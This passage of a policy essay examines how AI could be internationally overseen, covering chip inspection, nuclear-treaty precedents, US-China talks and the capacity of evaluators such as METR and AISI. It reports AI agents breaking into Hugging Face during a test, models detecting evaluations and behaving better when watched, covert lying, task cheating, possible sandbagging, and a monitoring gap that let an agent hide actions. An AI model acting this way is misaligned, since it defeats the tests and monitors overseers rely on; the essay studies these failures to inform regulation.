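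Destroying existing chips would give governments more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the equipment for superintelligence. They decided against recommending that chips be destroyed because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

### The advantage of a concentrated supply

Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material, because "there is only one TSMC and one ASML", while nine countries have nuclear weapons. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every advanced chip before anyone could hide it. The IAEA has never been able to start from so few sites, since many countries mine uranium and more than a dozen can enrich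 it.

This is the best argument for an inspectorate, and it answers much of the Chatham House objection. But it applies mainly to chips that TSMC has not yet made. Inspectors would still have to find the millions of chips already in use, and China is working hard to make advanced chips without TSMC or ASML.

A concentrated supply of chips will also help inspectors less if the chips end up in too many places. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres, where inspectors could find them. Small companies and universities could still use the chips, but they would depend on a few large providers for access.

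## Would rival governments accept inspection?

Inspectors can count chips and read power meters only where a government lets them in. For frontier AI, the governments that matter are mainly those of the United States and China, and each worries that the other will pull ahead. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear technology and failed to agree. Most countries later accepted nuclear inspection once it came with benefits, but the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and made inspection voluntary for themselves.

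### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and a State Department committee proposed giving them up in stages. The committee, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, did not think inspection alone could stop countries from building bombs. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

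Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it much tougher. In his version, as *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it, private companies would keep the mines. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the punishment might include a nuclear attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that point.

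The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan that reversed the order. The United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would set its own penalties. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

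Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the Security Council veto, which hardly mattered because countries could still go to war with a treaty violator whatever the Council decided. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, saw a more serious problem in the order of the steps. He said the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up its bombs. The United States could then have left the agreement with the information and kept all its bombs.

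A fairer order of steps probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

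### What countries got in return for nuclear inspection

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an international agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA opened on that basis in 1957. A country that received a reactor or fuel through the agency promised not to use it for weapons and let inspectors check. This was much easier to accept than Baruch's plan because no country had to give up its bombs or uranium mines.

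But sharing the technology also spread the means to misuse it. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered benefits to countries that accepted inspection and promised not to build nuclear weapons. It recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Each country also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, which may have mattered more to it than the other two benefits.

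The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and might expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would be exempt. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open civilian sites to inspectors, and the other three later made offers of their own. These inspections remain voluntary and exclude military sites.

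### What could the bargain be for AI?

Access to chips or models could persuade some governments to accept inspection. Altman's proposed forum would share AI with countries that followed its rules, much as Eisenhower offered reactors. This could attract countries without frontier developers, but it is less likely to attract China. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own.

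The United States doesn't seem eager to make the offer either. American officials kept chip export controls out of the September talks with China, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Chips are also hard to take back, and a buyer could use them for secret training, much as India misused its reactor. Access to a model on American computers would be safer to offer because the developer could cut it off, but that would also make China reluctant to depend on it.

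A second possibility is mutual assurance, in which each side accepts inspectors so that it can send its own. In 1991, after years of suspecting each other's nuclear programmes, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors could check vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not move freely around the factory.

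It is hard to design an AI inspection that would reassure one government without exposing the other's secrets. Suppose the United States would need to see inside 20 Chinese data centres to be confident that China had no secret training run, but China expects inspectors to learn its best training methods after seeing ten. No number of visits would satisfy both. China might refuse 20 visits but accept 20 power meters outside the buildings, because the meters would reveal much less about its methods. Inspection techniques that protect secrets could therefore help the two governments reach an agreement more than better access would.

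Shared fear of losing control of AI could also lead the two governments to cooperate. Bessent said future talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An AI system that escaped its developer in Shanghai might do its first damage there, so China has good reason to prevent such an escape whether or not the United States is watching, and it can do so without admitting foreign inspectors. It needs inspection in the United States only if it also fears that an American developer might lose control of its AI.

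That fear may not yet be strong enough to produce an agreement. Governments failed to reach one in 1946, even though Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb could do. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and Zaidi and Dafoe think its accident risks are harder to imagine. They also saw some grounds for hope in 2021, because today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their interests conflict less.

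### Why the leaders would have to open their own sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could exempt the nuclear powers' weapons from inspection because its main purpose was to stop other countries from getting them. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect countries that train few frontier models and miss most of the companies that train them. It would have had no authority to examine the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

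The leading AI countries also have more reason to keep advancing than nuclear powers have to keep building bombs. Once a nuclear power can strike back after a surprise attack, extra bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop giving a country an advantage, so a leading country that accepted limits might worry more about a rival cheating.

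Inspection is also harder because companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Washington would have to make these companies admit foreign inspectors, as it has done with chemical companies. In 1998 Congress passed a law to let international inspectors into private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If China demanded the same exemptions for its data centres, the inspections would probably not reassure American officials much.

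### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates its own developers properly, instead of sending international inspectors into most companies. To pass, a country might have to license frontier models above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

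Trade restrictions would pressure countries to pass inspection. Member countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. If a country's regulator let one developer skip its safety tests, the whole country could lose its certificate. Its other AI companies would then lose foreign customers too, which would give them a strong reason to demand better regulation.

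International penalties often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every country to write the trade bans into its own law as a condition of certification. Penalties would then apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to prevent them. But they acknowledge that if a major market left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

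Aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits national aviation authorities. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. They do not certify airlines. When an audit finds problems, ICAO can arrange help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

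ICAO can't ground an airline, but its member countries can refuse to let one in. The FAA also does its own assessments of foreign regulators. In May 2021, it downgraded Mexico's rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The penalty was costly, but existing flights between the two countries continued.

This approach has an advantage for rivals, because foreign auditors would deal mainly with officials and have fewer chances to learn a developer's secrets. But the auditors would also have to rely on those officials. A government that wanted to cheat could have its regulator hide violations, as Russia's sports ministry did with drug tests. Even an honest regulator can miss dangers, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The plan also excludes AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services,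 which is probably what a rival would most want to inspect.

Trade bans would be harder to apply to AI than to airlines. Officials can turn back an aircraft, but they can't easily tell which model helped design an imported washing machine. Few countries could do without American or Chinese AI, so the threat of a ban would work best against countries with less advanced AI. The United States would also need a national regulator before anyone could audit it, and Congress is still deciding whether to create one.

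### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments' talks in 2026 have been about warnings, not inspection.

On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, AP reported (Sedensky, 2026). Five days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for such incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November.

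In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Trump also opposed global AI regulation at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

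After the New York meeting, China's state news agency Xinhua said only that officials had discussed issues "relating to AI". On 26 September, China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words as the White House, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the dialogue to be based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

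In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. China also objected to American rules, issued three days before the meeting, that restrict remote access to advanced chips.

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the dialogue's planned November round took place.

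VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, who thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger an alert through the channel. But he said both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. Even an honest government might warn the other too late, since OpenAI itself was slow to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The article also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the September agreement might be close to the most that relations currently allow. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits.

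### The United Nations

The UN has started building institutions for AI, but none of them can inspect a developer. In July 2026, governments, scientists, companies and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a new international scientific panel was due to present its preliminary findings. A 2024 report by a UN advisory body had recommended both the dialogue and the panel, along with a small AI office, an exchange on standards and a fund to help poorer countries. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* argues that such measures could build trust without creating a cumbersome world regulator, and would give a voice to countries that use AI but do not develop it.

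These bodies could help governments agree on what the risks are, but they are unlikely to get inspectors into American data centres while Trump opposes global rules. China supports a UN role, which is easier because it has not yet had to accept inspections as part of it.

### Starting with willing countries

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN advisory body, propose an international AI agency that a coalition of committed countries, scientific institutions and companies could start. They think Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore are among the countries that could help to lead it. The agency would support common safety tests and incident reporting but would not license every model. They expect to need the two leading powers, the United States and China, eventually, but don't want to wait for either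 before starting.

Amodei also wants to start with a coalition, but his would be an alliance of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the alliance's standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

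Chesterman and Hall's coalition could seem more neutral than Amodei's, but without the United States it would have authority over few frontier developers. Amodei's could control most of the supply of advanced chips. But China might reasonably see it as an attempt to keep China behind, and Amodei says it should help democracies to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. China would have little reason to let such a coalition inspect its data centres.

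Even willing countries would have to reconcile their rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions' rules cover similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. A coalition wanting to certify its members would first have to agree on which models its rules covered.

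The NPT shows that an agreement can start without every major power. It took effect in 1970, but France and China did not join until 1992. Both already had nuclear weapons, so the treaty could still do its main job of keeping those weapons from spreading to more countries. But an AI coalition without China would leave one of the two leading countries free to train any AI model it wanted.

A coalition that included the United States could at least avoid Baruch's mistake by opening its own data centres first. American and allied inspectors could test power meters and chip counts at a few commercial sites and publish what the methods exposed, including any secrets. China could then judge how much it would have to reveal and decide whether to let inspectors in.

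## Could the officials know enough to judge a model?

Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips, but someone would still have to judge whether the models trained there were dangerous. Few people know how to do that, and AI developers employ many of them. Some government agencies and nonprofits have built good teams anyway, but their tests are becoming less informative as models improve, and hiring more staff alone won't fix that.

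### Who tests frontier models now

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that tests frontier models. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, who came from universities, AI safety groups and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

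CAISI, the American equivalent, gets $10 million a year, according to the same column. If Congress puts its new regulator in the Commerce Department alongside CAISI, the United States will start from a much smaller base than Britain's.

Both agencies publish some of their results. In late 2024, they released the results of joint tests on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute). In September 2025, CAISI reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models, but it has to ask the developer to test most American frontier models.

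Government testers may also know things that private ones don't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says their deep knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis helps them judge how an attacker might get past a model's safeguards.

The EU AI Office has wider legal powers than either agency. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, policy officials and people whose job is to promote AI. It pays for some outside technical help, including from METR, which advises it on how to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

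METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has around 35 employees and secured about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Those commitments are seven times CAISI's annual budget.

### Pay, secrecy and changing sides

METR still can't hire enough researchers, even though its job adverts have offered up to $503,000 a year. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the shortage was of talent, not money. At that salary, CAISI's whole budget would pay about 20 people, with nothing left for computing. Many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join, but a large new regulator probably couldn't count on finding enough people willing to do the same. Congress could let the regulator pay above the usual civil service scale, as it already does for several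 bank and securities regulators.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR in 2022, and at least one METR researcher has moved to Anthropic. An oversight body has good reason to hire people who have trained models, because they know where to look for hidden problems. But an official who hopes to join a developer later has a reason not to upset it, and one who has just left a developer may still own shares in it. A regulator could ban its officials from owning developers' shares and make them wait a year or two before working for a developer they had judged. A longer wait would better protect the regulator's independence, but would also put off recruits it badly needs.

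AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. According to the *Mint* column, they talk privately about their worries over new AI systems, and many want the government to intervene more. The public therefore can't hear these worries from some of the people best placed to judge them. A narrower agreement could protect technical secrets while leaving staff free to take safety concerns to legislators.

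Some secrecy is necessary because evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers attacked it in May 2026, possibly to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its systems and tried to trick its staff with fake messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to queries from outsiders. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give a small nonprofit access to its best unreleased model.

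### Relying on developers for access

For years, evaluators had no agreed right of access to models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had only tried out informal pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had no formal commitments on access. It also quotes an earlier warning from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation METR grew out of, that the center could not reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing some further training of its own.

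Access has improved a lot since then, but it is still mostly voluntary. AISI got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model because Anthropic agreed to provide it. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four developers it reviewed in early 2026 also let it read their models' raw "chains of thought" (the text a model writes while working through a problem).

Evaluators also rely on developers for free use of their models, and a developer that disliked a finding could offer less the next time. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. The British government will rely on developers on a larger scale. Its new biosecurity programme will get £165 million of public money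 and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

Officials would also have little time. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, points to an executive order in which President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before wider release. She thinks assessing them that quickly would take "massive public sector expertise". METR needs at least one to two weeks to make a single measurement of what a model can do.

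### What a test can show

If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator knows it has that ability, but the evaluator learns much less if it fails. The model may lack the skill, or it may have needed better tools, clearer instructions or more time. It might even have failed on purpose.

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete about half the time. METR defines length as the time a human expert takes, and for most tasks it hires professionals and times them. It then gives the model suitable tools, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks and lets the model try each of the main tasks six times, about 1,000 attempts in all. Finally, it fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate is 50%.

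A model's attempts at the test tasks could in theory finish in a day. In practice, testing takes longer because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to check whether the model cheated, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model, and at one point in 2026 its list of unmeasured models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

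This method works well only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest ones. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A month later, METR corrected a calculation error, which cut recent models' results by up to 20%. METR warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling assumptions as models mastered the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

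If the law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, a regulator could not tell from METR's result for Opus 4.6 whether the requirement applied to it. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. If METR added 50 tasks that each took an expert 40 hours, and had three experts try each one, it would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work.

Evaluators therefore look at more than scores. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its results. Those answers are useful evidence, but they left METR relying partly on OpenAI's word.

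Experts can also judge a developer's argument when no test settles the question. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### Models that recognise a test

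Some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, much as drivers slow down when they notice a speed camera. Researchers call this ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness".

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some taken from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, while people scored 0.92. The researchers asked the models directly, so the experiment showed that models could recognise tests, but not that they usually thought about whether they were being tested.

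That September, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published evidence that such thoughts affect behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by lying or hiding information from its users. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the text described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

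The same month, Anthropic tried another approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was artificial. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test, according to Apollo Research (2026). These observations came from ordinary testing rather than controlled experiments, so they don't show how much the models changed their behaviour. But such speculation can still make a test useless. In Apollo's preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card.

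Evaluators knew about these cases because the models wrote their suspicions down. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing them. An evaluator might then see a well-behaved model and have no sign that anything was wrong.

### An example with 40 models

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year to an oversight body, and 2 of them are dangerous. The body's tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the body blocks every flagged model. The table shows what would happen in an average year, and what would change if the tests flagged only 40% of dangerous models.

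| | 80% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous models released | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Safe models blocked | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Chance that a blocked model is dangerous | 30% | 17% |
| Chance that a released model is dangerous | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Even with the better tests, about 70% of the blocked models are safe, because safe models are much more common than unsafe ones. Most developers who complained about being blocked would be right, so the body would need a quick way to recheck blocked models.

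Detection might fall to 40% if dangerous models learned to recognise the tests. The body would then miss three times as many dangerous models and still block as many safe ones. Its officials might not notice for years, because they would block an average of 4.6 models a year instead of 5.4, and chance could easily cause a difference that small.

A second test would help if it failed for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests each caught 80% of dangerous models, and the body blocked any model that failed either one, it would miss an average of 0.08 dangerous models a year (2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and block 7.2 safe ones. But if a model could recognise both tests, the second would add little except false alarms. Evidence of what the model did in ordinary use would be a better check, and the developer usually holds that evidence.

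### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can look for that evidence. In September 2026, Amodei promised them employee-like access at Anthropic, and Altman soon matched the offer at OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed they should have "editorial independence".

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less freedom than they did in public. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers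 signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on similar risks. The six can't share what they learn even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

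Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. It has also begun working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. In his November essay, Amodei described the embedded-evaluator programme as a voluntary commitment that Anthropic had made on its own.

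OpenAI's November programme is narrower. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's safety tests, though it and OpenAI plan a longer review in early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

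None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons but agreed not to do so just because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

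In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had reportedly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project. Fair or not, the firings could make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell the new assessors.

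OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

### What outside reviewers have found so far

Even limited access can be useful. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used computers that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

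OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, though they expected more openness in future.

In an 11-week review of Anthropic published in November, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's evidence included results from unreleased models, so outsiders could not have measured this from released products. METR also interviewed staff, who reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times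 as productive with Anthropic's best internal model, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In its spring review of four developers, by contrast, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

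Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks. He also said this review was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement). His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out letting a second evaluator see the full evidence in confidence. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would at least know that the conclusion was in doubt.

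### Who chooses the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries several of the experts quoted by Reuters. Ramos also asks how the companies will select these evaluators. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report shows that a company's chosen evaluator can be blunt. But the company still decides what each evaluator examines and whether to invite it back.

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank's regulator sends the examiners, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

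Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wants a diverse range of evaluators and considers AISI a good candidate. AISI has the staff and no commercial ties, but American politicians may not want a British agency judging American companies. CAISI is too small to test every frontier model itself. It could start by assigning evaluators and spot-checking their work, as in the Gujarat experiment. That would take far fewer people, though they would have to be skilled enough to notice what an evaluator had missed.

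## What powers would the body need, and who would hold it to account?

Officials who find a dangerous model need the legal power to act. Their useful options depend on how far the developer has got. Before training, they can judge only the developer's plans. They have much better evidence after an incident, but by then people may already have been harmed.

### Four chances to act

Before training, an oversight body could demand the developer's plans, inspect its security and delay the run until the developer fixed any weaknesses. This is the only stage at which a delay would keep the model from existing. But officials couldn't test the model yet, so they would have to guess its abilities from the size of the run and from earlier models. If they overestimated those abilities, they would hold up harmless research.

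Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. The Hugging Face break-in happened at this stage, so a power that covered only commercial releases would not have prevented it. The body would need the power to enter the company, read activity logs, check how well the test network is sealed off and, if necessary, stop the work. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, wants independent audits to cover testing environments for this reason. At one university, she found that a chatbot meant to answer general questions had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, and no rule required them to.

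Just before release, the body could block a model or limit it to vetted users. A block prevents misuse by the public, but the developer could still use the model internally, and thieves could still steal it.

After an incident, the body could demand evidence, fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model. Demanding evidence achieves little if a company can lie without penalty. Anthropic's June framework would therefore include civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

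| Stage | Useful powers | What they could prevent | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Demand plans; inspect security; delay the run | Training a model the developer can't protect | Dangers nobody predicted |
| Before internal use | Enter; test; read logs; block or delay use | Escapes from tests; unchecked use in AI research | Secret projects the body doesn't know about |
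| Before release | Block; restrict to vetted users | Misuse by the public | Theft; harm inside the company |
| After an incident | Demand evidence; recall; fine | A repeat of the incident | The harm already done |

A recall can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Officials could order companies to stop hosting or selling the model, which would make it less convenient to use, and they could warn hospitals and banks about the attacks it makes easier. But the last fully effective decision is the one made before release. At that point, the body could ask for a staged release, in which defenders get the model first. Gadinis describes a similar step by Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave its most capable model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

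### What the European Commission can do

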